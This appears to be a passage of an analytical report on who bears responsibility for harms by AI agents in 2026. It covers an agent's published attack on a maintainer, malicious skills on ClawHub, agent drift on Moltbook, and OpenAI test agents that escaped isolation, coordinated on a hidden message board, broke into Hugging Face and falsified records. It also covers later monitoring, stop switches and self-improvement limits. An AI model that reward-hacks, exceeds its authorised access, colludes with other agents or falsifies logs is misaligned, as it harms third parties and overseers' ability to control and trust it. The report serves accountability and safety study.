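| OpenClaw's developers | Supplied a template that let the agent rewrite its instructions | That some users would leave agents unsupervised | Unseen changes to the file |
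| Model companies | Supplied several models, among which the operator switched | Only what passed through their own model | The text, if the model had refused to attack a named person |
| GitHub | Hosted the agent's account | Little before the article; more once people complained | Continued activity, by suspending the account |
| Shambaugh | Applied a published policy | Nothing that should have changed the decision | Nothing reasonable |

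The operator deserves most of the blame. They protected their own personal data by running the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, but they did very little to prevent harm to others, letting it publish to a public blog without review. The model companies deserve a smaller share. Shambaugh found only a plain description of a character, with none of the elaborate tricks that people use to get around a model's safeguards. A model that can so easily be steered into a personal attack needs better training, although no company could see everything the agent was doing.

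Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive. He also asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record, and the AI Incident Database's *Report 6894* (2026) preserves his description of the case. The news site Ars Technica had covered the story with quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to Shambaugh. The site admitted the error and the reporter apologised. Readers therefore knew who was responsible for the false quotations, but the agent's operator is still anonymous.

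### Skills written by strangers

Even a careful user may install a malicious skill that someone else wrote. When attackers began filling ClawHub with harmful skills early in 2026, a publisher needed only a description file and an account more than a week old, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). The attackers imitated the names of popular skills and inflated download counts and ratings. A skill runs with all the agent's permissions, so a malicious one can reach saved passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, as *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, explains.

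The security company Koi audited 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, or 12%. It later raised the count to 824 as the registry grew, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026). By 5 February another security team had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to 12 accounts, one of which had published 677 of them.

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared three snapshots of the ClawHub registry and found that the number of visible skills had nearly doubled in 91 days. More than half of the skills listed in June dated from just two months. Few people seem to have looked at most of the skills, since about 78% had neither a star nor a comment, and the top tenth received 47% of all downloads. Of the skills that Xiong and Zhang could read, 85% showed signs of using privileges such as access to files, the network or passwords. A skill can have a legitimate need for such access,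 as one that sorts email has to open the email, but the access makes a bad skill more dangerous.

ClawHub had no automated scanning at first. After the attacks, OpenClaw arranged for VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, to check published skills and re-scan them daily, but warned that this was "not a silver bullet". That caution was justified, since Xiong and Zhang found that three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had checked, or 38%. The scanners look for different things, so this doesn't mean that 38% of the skills are dangerous. But a user who sees one approval and one warning has no good way to choose between them.

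Advice to users can hide this difficulty. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) recommends installing skills only from ClawHub and screening them with a tool called Skill Vetter. Skill Vetter is itself a skill on ClawHub, so the user has to trust one stranger's skill to screen the others.

ClawHub's operators are much better placed than its users to prevent this harm. A user sees a single skill with a plausible name, but the operators could see that one account had published hundreds. They could have limited new publishers, verified the identities of those whose skills handle passwords, and delayed publication until a scan had finished. They can also warn everyone who installed a skill that turns out to be malicious. Fake names and ratings are old tricks on software registries, so the operators could have expected them even though they couldn't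 predict each attack.

Honest skill authors have a narrower duty, because they don't know which other skills, accounts or models a user will combine with their own. They can state what the skill reads, changes and sends, and make it ask the user before doing anything with lasting effects. The skill that edits SOUL.md does some of this by telling the agent to get the user's explicit approval before scheduling its daily job. If an update needs more access, the author should have to ask again, because the user agreed only to the earlier version.

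### When agents influence one another

Moltbook, a forum that opened in January 2026, brought together agents with different owners. It works like the discussion site Reddit, except that only agents are supposed to post. Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million registrations by 2 February, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026). *Agents of Chaos*, a study of agents' failures, gives 2.6 million for the forum's first weeks. Both figures count registrations rather than active agents.

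*MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month. They posted more after receiving many upvotes, and their later posts drifted further from the personalities in their profiles. They developed local customs and objected when other agents broke them. Threads with hostile early posts had more conflict in later replies, although agents rarely escalated a quarrel and more often stopped answering. A user who approved an agent's personality at the start of the month could therefore have had a somewhat different agent by the end, partly because other users' agents had upvoted its posts.

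Researchers disagree about how social the agents' activity was. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found many of the statistical patterns of human online communities. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) also found a well-connected network but little sustained exchange, and suggests that much of the activity may be a thin imitation of conversation. Both can be right, since posts and replies can follow familiar patterns without the agents forming relationships. The drift in *MoltNet* matters more for safety, because agents can pick up one another's habits even without such relationships.

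It is also unclear how much of the behaviour was the agents' own. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes the forum as having no human users in the interaction loop. But Shambaugh cites an early estimate by researchers at Tsinghua University that humans posing as agents produced 54% of the activity, and *Let There Be Claws* concludes that public posts can't show how much was prompted by humans and how much was autonomous. Blaming the agents for a hostile thread may therefore excuse a person who started it.

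Suppose 40 agents with 40 different owners join a forum thread, and their replies grow more hostile until they are all abusing a stranger. Each owner will find only two rude comments in their own agent's log. Only the forum's operator can see all 80, so the operator should watch for such patterns, slow the thread down and keep the records. Moltbook's operator also has some influence over the agents, because joining adds a recurring routine from the site to an agent's files, as Willison describes. Moltbook at first required only an unverified account on the social network X, which made owners hard to find. The forum is now easier to hold to account because Meta bought it in March 2026, according to a Reuters report listed in *Form Without Function* (2026).

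Rathbun's operator said that the agent had spent time on Moltbook before it wrote about Shambaugh. Nobody has shown that this affected the article. If it did, posts by agents whose owners have never heard of matplotlib were part of the cause, and it would be unreasonable to blame those owners.

### What users can fairly be asked to do

Singapore's government gave users an explicit role in January 2026, when it published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. The framework is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that deploy agents. Under it, they should limit the risks in advance, keep humans accountable and apply technical controls. They should also enable end users to act responsibly, by telling them what the agent can do and training them where necessary.

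This order makes sense for a company, because the company gives employees information and support to carry out their duties. An OpenClaw user at home has no employer to provide either, and is not a deployer under EU law if they use the agent only for personal purposes. Someone else has to do the organisation's part, most naturally the OpenClaw project, through its default settings and warnings, and ClawHub.

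The main objection to giving users duties is that they can't inspect what they run. OpenClaw's documentation tells users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and read them first. But many users can't read code, and a skill's written instructions may look harmless until the agent combines them with something else. Professional scanners give conflicting results for more than a third of the skills, so it is unfair to blame an ordinary user for choosing a bad one from the official registry.

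In June 2026, a German court rejected a similar attempt to leave the checking to users. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. Google had argued that users can check the answers themselves and know not to trust AI blindly, but the court treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business. The case concerned a company's statements to the public, so it doesn't settle what duties OpenClaw's developers or users have. But its reasoning counts against the view that a supplier need only warn users to check everything.

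The same reasoning doesn't help the operator of MJ Rathbun, because when the agent published an article, the operator's position was closer to Google's than to that of someone reading a search result. Schneier argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them and hold the deployer responsible, as it holds a company responsible for the people it hires. He points to Air Canada, which lost after arguing in court that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

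Users can still control much of what an agent can do without understanding its code. Limiting permissions is the best place to start, because a limit enforced by the computer works even if the agent loses or rewrites its instructions. Krebs on Security (2026) also stresses isolating agents so that their operators control who can talk to them. Users should protect other people too, by requiring approval before an agent publishes, spends money or writes to strangers, which leaves it far fewer ways to hurt them.

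Backups are inexpensive and would have let Yue restore the lost emails with little trouble. They can also preserve earlier versions of SOUL.md if the agent can't alter the copies. But they don't help someone in Shambaugh's position, because they can't repair a damaged reputation.

Supervision has to be selective. Nobody can watch a 59-hour work session, and people run such agents largely so that they don't have to. Suppose an agent takes 500 steps a day, and three of them send something to a stranger or permanently delete something. Users can fairly be expected to review those three steps, but not all 500. Developers have to make this possible by building the agent to flag those three and wait for the user's answer before taking them.

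When something goes wrong, the user should stop the agent, save its files and logs, and tell the people it harmed. Yue described her case publicly within days, in enough detail for others to learn from it. Rathbun's operator published the agent's instructions, which was useful, but only after six days, during which the agent kept running. Users should also report malicious skills to the registry, though they can report only the ones they recognise.

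Some security specialists think these precautions don't address the underlying problem. Dania Durnas of Aikido Security, whom Shambaugh quotes, advises people not to use OpenClaw at all because it is only useful when it is dangerous. Her warning is fair for an agent that can act freely on the internet, but too sweeping for one that is only allowed to read a calendar.

These duties can't be enforced against someone nobody can find. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes a proposal by three Harvard researchers to treat AI systems somewhat as medieval English law treated dogs. Owners are responsible for their dogs, with stricter rules for dangerous ones, while unowned animals need other kinds of control. MJ Rathbun had an owner, but nothing identified who it was. Shambaugh wants rules that would let people trace an agent to its operator and would require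 platforms to enforce them. In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST made agent identity a priority in its work on agents.

An identity requirement inside OpenClaw would achieve little, because anyone can remove it from open-source code. Platforms such as GitHub are better placed to ask for the name of an accountable person when an agent opens an account, and they could keep that name private unless somebody shows evidence of harm. A determined attacker would give a false name or hide that the account belongs to an agent. But the operator of MJ Rathbun seems to have been more careless than malicious, and might have read the agent's blog more closely if their name had been on file.

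## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026: who knew and who decided

It can take a week to find out whose AI agents did the damage, even when their operator is a large company with its own security staff. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to, but some of its staff had seen warning signs as early as May, and others had twice judged that testing could continue.

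Most of the public evidence about those judgments comes from a technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. OpenAI knew outside reviewers would publish their own findings, which gave it a reason to be accurate, but it chose what to include in the report.

### Warning signs in May and June

On 8 May, during a training run, OpenAI unintentionally set an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on internet files the agent wasn't allowed to reach. While looking for a workaround, the agent happened to leave a file on an internal server that supplied OpenAI's agents with software. On 12 May another agent, which was missing a different file, left a note there asking others to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became an unplanned message board. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login, so they didn't have to break in to use the server.

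Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed that agents had reached the internet against the rules. From then on, somebody at the company knew about both habits behind the July incident. OpenAI doesn't identify the team or the people it told. OpenAI writes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a companion statement OpenAI published the same day, uses "should have", which comes much closer to accepting blame.

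OpenAI was also testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well an AI can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure the most they could do. On 26 June, agents in one of these tests gained administrator control of the software server. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted security staff to suspicious activity. They traced it to the ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

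The on-call staff knew enough to see that the agents had gone outside the test, even though an alert about hacking can look like a sign that a hacking test is working. Each task required the agent to attack a particular program through a particular weakness, and OpenAI's own server wasn't a target. The staff apparently didn't know how far the agents had gone, since responders found the administrator-level takeover only on 5 July.

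They found it because the agents had used the server so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July. OpenAI took the server offline, cancelled the shared login and rebuilt the server. On 6 July it reported the flaw behind the takeover to JFrog, which makes the server's software. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not yet know about the message board or see why the agents' communication mattered. But the on-call staff had found the message board eight days before the investigation began. Fortune (2026), reporting on OpenAI's August talk at the Black Hat security conference, wrote that the company discovered the messages in early July and removed the agents' ability to post them. Both accounts could be right if the people repairing the server knew about the messages but their leaders, who had the authority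 to keep the tests closed, did not.

### The intrusion and its discovery

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that, in the restart, OpenAI's researchers launched at least tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In their records, the first agents started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and some were exchanging messages again by 17:00 the next day.

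The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. OpenAI reports that they ran commands on 41 of the production servers that process datasets and took complete control of at least one machine. They copied stored secrets, including logins for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and staff messaging service, and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face's timeline, quoted at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days from 9 July. The agents were inside Hugging Face's own systems for a little over half of that time. The only customer content they opened was five datasets, which seemed to be connected with ExploitGym or a similar test. The damage to Hugging Face probably went far beyond those datasets, since it had to rebuild about a third of its systems, according to *AI Agents Infiltrated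 Hugging Face Months Before Hack* (Cross, 2026).

Many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected outside process ended the agents' runs. Nobody at OpenAI yet knew about the attack, so nobody there can have stopped them to protect Hugging Face. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it.

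On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems, which agents had also been attacking. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face logins among the files the agents had stored in an outside account, and on 20 July they warned Hugging Face to replace those logins. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its own investigation had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail.

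OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July. It first described the more capable of the two models as "pre-release", then specified a week later that it was a research prototype the company had never intended to release. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is publicly available. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, defends such dated corrections because they let readers see what a company believed at each point. They also help establish who knew what.

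### What each contributor supplied

Many agents contributed to the attack. The agent that started the July message board suggested looking for Hugging Face logins. A second agent found 14 that their owners had left exposed online, posted them for the others and later got the first secrets out of a Hugging Face server. A third repeated the theft and published instructions. A fourth took over a server, then assigned tasks to the others. Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents that sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and about 700 that joined the attack.

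The agents' habits came partly from training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got hold of the original, copied it into its answer and earned a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI later found that such cheating had increased during a training run that helped to produce the research model, as had data sharing between agents that were meant to work alone.

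Unsolvable tasks gave the agents a reason to act on these habits. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved. OpenAI already had the results needed to identify these tasks. ExploitGym's makers had also estimated that 30% to 40% of the targets were impossible to exploit in the intended way.

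OpenAI's accounts rarely name teams, so the table divides its staff by the jobs they did.

| Contributor | What it controlled | What OpenAI's account assigns to it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training staff | Training tasks and rewards | Some impossible tasks; rewards for cheating that they had missed |
| OpenAI's testing and infrastructure staff | The number of agents, their time limits, the shared login and the safeguards | Safeguards switched off; no monitoring of the agents' reasoning in these tests |
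| OpenAI's security responders and their leaders | Whether to stop or restart a run | Early signs that they did not escalate or understand |
| ExploitGym's makers | The tasks and the published description of the scoring | Tasks that may be impossible, which they had acknowledged |
| JFrog | The server's software | Flaws that nobody had known about |
| Hugging Face | Its own servers and secrets | Flaws that nobody had known about |
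| Users of Hugging Face and other services | Their own logins and applications | Logins left exposed online; one application that anyone could reach without logging in |

Everyone in the table made some difference, but the outsiders had little chance of preventing this harm. JFrog couldn't see how OpenAI used its software, and OpenAI gave thousands of agents the same login. A user who left a login online was careless, because they could expect a thief to try it, but that doesn't excuse whoever tries it. ExploitGym's makers had no part in running the test, according to Hugging Face.

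OpenAI's staff appear three times, and they controlled most of the conditions that made the others' mistakes dangerous. They could have retired the unsolved tasks or rewarded agents for reporting that a task was impossible. OpenAI now plans to reward models for such reports, which would have been a reasonable precaution before the incident too, because people had known for at least a decade that AI systems find unintended ways to earn rewards.

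### An ordinary security failure or a new kind of behaviour?

Some observers see a familiar kind of negligence. Schneier asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against hacking. Such a charge would be separate from the lawsuit that California later brought. He compares the incident to the Morris worm, a program that a student released as an experiment in 1988 and that spread across the early internet. One of his readers replied that prosecutors proved intent in that case, whereas OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness. Whether OpenAI acted intentionally or recklessly matters more for a criminal charge than for deciding whether it is to blame.

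Much of the timeline fits Schneier's view. Separate logins, following up on alerts and finding the cause of a failure before restarting a system are all old precautions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes a company that missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

OpenAI was already using AI monitors to read models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests, where they might have helped. The company calculates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying the incident. An early alert also doesn't guarantee a good decision, since the run continued after a different tool gave two weeks' warning on 27 June.

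The rival view is that the agents acted as a group in a way that no single team could see. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking others without authorisation. The records of the agents' reasoning suggest that they influenced one another. One agent hesitated because running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised and might do real harm. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant agent took this as permission.

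Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in. A few refused, and one wrote that taking over Hugging Face's servers was "clearly unethical". Other agents, often under pressure, ruined their chances of succeeding at their own tasks in order to collect information for the group. A developer would normally expect an agent to pursue the task it was given, so tests on single agents could easily miss this behavior.

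Willison can see how a company might overlook a tiny share of its agents leaving one another messages on a software server. That is a fair defence for the first half of May, but not for the following weeks, because two groups of staff noticed the messages, one in late May and the other on 27 June. No one at OpenAI had both reports and the job of deciding what they meant.

The collective view better explains why the July repair failed. OpenAI fixed the flaw it had found and erased the messages, as a security team would with a compromised server. But the research model had trained while the message board existed, and rebuilding the server didn't change what the model had learned. The agent that started the main July board had no information about any earlier one, and came up with the idea independently within hours of starting an impossible task. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting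 harder* (2026) reports researchers' warning that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents, and the failed repair is good evidence for that.

The restart on 7 July is therefore the hardest decision to defend. It mattered more than the advice of 27 June because the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to runs that OpenAI launched after the restart. Stopping the June run would have helped only if it had led somebody to ask why agents were attacking the company's server. By 7 July, responders knew that agents had seized administrator control, and they had spent two days repairing the damage. In their favour, they had closed the route they knew about, and the agents escaped through another flaw that nobody had discovered. But the repair did not address why the agents had tried to take over the server.

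Someone who had followed the agents since May would have seen those with impossible tasks turn to the shared server, ask one another for help and reach the internet. That person could have expected the same from a far larger group with the same tasks, though nobody could have predicted the details of the July attack. This is an example of the learnability condition, and it counts against the company, which had the records but let each team read only part of them.

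OpenAI describes the agents' behaviour as dangerous actions "that no human directed". This is true of each step of the attack, and Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, also concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). But people at OpenAI chose the tasks, the rewards, the number of agents and the safeguards. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security. If so, the people who trained the model share the blame with those who guarded the server. This makes little difference to Hugging Face, because both groups work for OpenAI.

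### What outsiders could find out

Hugging Face investigated first, without knowing whose agents it was dealing with. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's own AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion. Hugging Face then tried to use leading commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the providers' safety filters blocked requests containing the attackers' commands because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) repeats this account. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days.

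The safeguards therefore hindered Hugging Face, while OpenAI had switched off its own for the agents doing the damage. Hugging Face doesn't treat this as an argument against safeguards, but it advises other companies to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack. That advice is sensible for a company with its own servers and security staff, but a small firm would struggle to follow it. The model providers could help more people by vetting defenders in advance and giving them fuller access. OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme only after the attack.

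Hugging Face also closed the weaknesses in its own systems that the agents had used. After the agents spread through those systems over a weekend, it changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

The independent review examined the agents' behaviour in more depth. OpenAI agreed to it on 29 July and at first planned for two days on its premises, but the visit grew to six days as the reviewers found gaps in the data. They received about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the message board, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free access to its models, worth about $400,000.

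Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI and Hugging Face had both concluded that the agents were trying to steal the answers. Many agents could already produce the right answers by cheating, but believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. The scorer didn't check this, so they could have submitted those answers days earlier and passed. A staff member reading the message board on 9 July could have seen the misunderstanding forming.

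The review also has weaknesses that its authors describe frankly:

- They couldn't question the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack.
- They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they can't rule out that it misled them.
- At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained records that agents had falsified. Those they found were small tests, but they might have missed subtler ones.
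- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their text, although they write that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions beyond what they mark.

OpenAI states that none of the attempts to falsify records it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The reviewers found altered entries in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both statements can be true if the graders and monitors use logs different from those transcripts, but an investigator would want to know which logs the agents couldn't alter, and the two accounts leave that open.

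OpenAI also decided what the reviewers could ask. The two sides agreed on seven questions, six of which resemble questions the reviewers had proposed for such investigations. OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. The agreed review period ran from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the training in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The reviewers were also not to judge OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation or its planned repairs.

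In September, Cross reported that the agents had begun probing Hugging Face users' accounts on 13 May, well before the July intrusion. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that searched the site that day with somebody's exposed login, looking for a missing file. On 26 May, other agents found six more exposed logins and used them to create a repository there. The 26 May activity came from an unrelated piece of research, and OpenAI has found no evidence linking it to the July intrusion, but it was the same type of behaviour towards the same company, six weeks earlier. What OpenAI should have expected in July depends partly on whether anyone there recognised the behaviour at the time.

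The period under review included the advice of 27 June and the restart of 7 July, but the reviewers' questions didn't cover either. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled the early warnings, and has promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. In its August accounts, it doesn't identify who did either job that summer.

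## Limits that developers set themselves, and who checks them

Since that summer, OpenAI has built a switch that can stop any of its research jobs within a minute, and has described the reviews a model must pass before staff or customers use it. OpenAI wrote those rules itself, as Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote theirs. Such rules matter most when a company uses its newest model to help build the next one, because customers never see that work.

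### Models that help to build the next model

The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote the program around an unchanged language model. Large laboratories also change the model itself. One model writes training code, runs experiments and checks results, and staff use that work to train a successor, which does a larger share of the work on the next model. Each model is an artifact in Hughes and colleagues' sense, and the staff are the observers. They learn a great deal from each model, but they can infer much less from its tests about the model two or three steps later.

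A check before release comes too late when a laboratory uses a model in its own research. When a software firm sells an agent to a furniture shop, somebody can at least ask for a test at the time of sale. Internal use involves no handover, so the model may have introduced a fault into its successor's training before an outsider has seen either of them.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes recursive self-improvement as a wide range of activities. At one end, AI companies have for years used models to speed up calculations on their chips and to write code that filters data. At the other end, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, without people intervening or understanding. Amodei thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that it would be "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to allow it.

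Most of the public evidence on how much AI contributes to its own development comes from the companies. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company said its internal index of model capability had risen steadily with no significant speed-up, and it attributed one model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment. But The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains in an interview published on 29 November.

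Both statements could be true. Research may have been getting harder, so that AI's help only kept progress steady, or Kavukcuoglu may have meant the more mundane end of Amodei's range. The 88% figure doesn't resolve this, because it measures how many changes people took part in, not how much they contributed. An engineer who quickly approves ten of an agent's proposals has arguably steered all ten. If a laboratory makes 10,000 changes a week, the other 12% is 1,200 changes that nobody steered.

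### OpenAI's pauses and its stop switch

OpenAI twice stopped some of its most advanced work in the two months after it learned of the Hugging Face incident. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards, for its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. The reasons given in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* are the incident and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks.

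That level comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company last published in full in April 2025. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. The August pause was therefore consistent with a limit OpenAI had set more than a year earlier. OpenAI also said it was rewriting the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The new version may well be stricter, but a company that can revise a limit when it becomes inconvenient is less tightly bound than one that needs someone else's permission to do so.

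The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. It came after an agent in training gained limited internet access. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a monitor detected the incident within 15 minutes, a person began looking into it three minutes later, and staff stopped the job after two and a half hours.

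OpenAI can now stop a job much faster. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops output if the system itself fails. The system doesn't speed up the decision, so if most of the delay in September was spent working out what to do, it would have saved very little time. It wouldn't have helped at all on 27 June, when on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop. A job now stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. For other kinds of bad behaviour, someone may still have to be willing to interrupt a colleague's expensive experiment.

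### Who reviews OpenAI's models

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into three stages. A safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage.

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work | The model's alignment, filters and monitoring |
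| External deployment | Customers use it | Alignment, filters and investigation of misuse afterwards |

For self-improvement, the move to internal deployment matters most. Until then, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation, because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Afterwards, the model can reach the internet and the company's messages, source code and internal infrastructure, so OpenAI depends much more on the model behaving well. It tests the model's behaviour beforehand, partly by replaying records of earlier coding work to see what the new model tends to do. These tests are useful, but they use work given to the previous model, and a more capable model may soon get different work.

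The research stage has its own risks because OpenAI sometimes uses much larger groups of agents there than customers could. Its example is 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Nobody can read everything that so many agents do, so OpenAI also has automated monitors check all such work by its most advanced models.

OpenAI wants to go further and require safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, says that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most advanced). But it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because OpenAI doubts that anyone can yet make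 them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Training runs can therefore continue for now on weaker evidence than OpenAI would like.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, which the company's leaders can accept or reject. A committee of the board oversees their decisions. In 2024 OpenAI said that this committee could delay a release until it was satisfied about safety, but a model can help build its successor long before release. The advisory group also makes the final decision when staff disagree about whether to make an incident public. Any employee may propose disclosure, which is sensible because the people who notice a problem are often not the people whose project it would embarrass.

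### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, according to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). No incident prompted the delay. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

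Anthropic is also trying out a limit on self-improvement. After training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model in research meant to make later models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). In terms of the definition of open-endedness, the observers get two more weeks to learn from one artifact before it helps produce the next.

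The rule leaves Anthropic to decide whether a model advances the frontier and which research aims at capabilities. An agent that finds a bug in the training code may make the next model both safer and more capable. A researcher in a hurry could describe that work as safety or capabilities research, so somebody outside the project should classify it.

Anthropic alone will also judge whether six weeks were enough. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei could postpone training again "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". His willingness to wait is welcome, but an outsider couldn't apply that test. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining a model and be using the same time and computing power for the later stages of its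 training. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. An evaluator working inside the company could check whether this had happened.

Anthropic has committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access, and has started working with them, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). These evaluators can see much more than readers of a published report, but seeing a problem doesn't give them the power to stop anything.

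Anthropic had written thresholds for automated research into its Responsible Scaling Policy by October 2024. A model would reach a threshold if it could do all the work of a junior researcher working remotely, or if it could speed up progress so much that one year brought as much as two years had between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic estimated that "effective" computing, which counts better methods as well as more chips, had grown about 35-fold a year in that period, so two years of progress in one would mean roughly 1,000-fold growth. Under that version of the policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision, then shared it with the board and a trust that helps to choose the directors.

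Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, but the old thresholds still show how hard it is to set one. The first depends on which tasks are chosen to represent a junior researcher's job. The second requires the company to forecast the speed-up, or it will learn that it has crossed the threshold only after the speed-up has begun. Google DeepMind's two accounts of its own progress suggest that even a company with all the data may find such a speed-up hard to recognise.

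Commercial pressure on these decisions has grown. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The shares rose on the news of the delay (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026). So investors don't always punish caution, but they may react differently if a competitor releases a much better model during a longer pause.

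### Google DeepMind's framework

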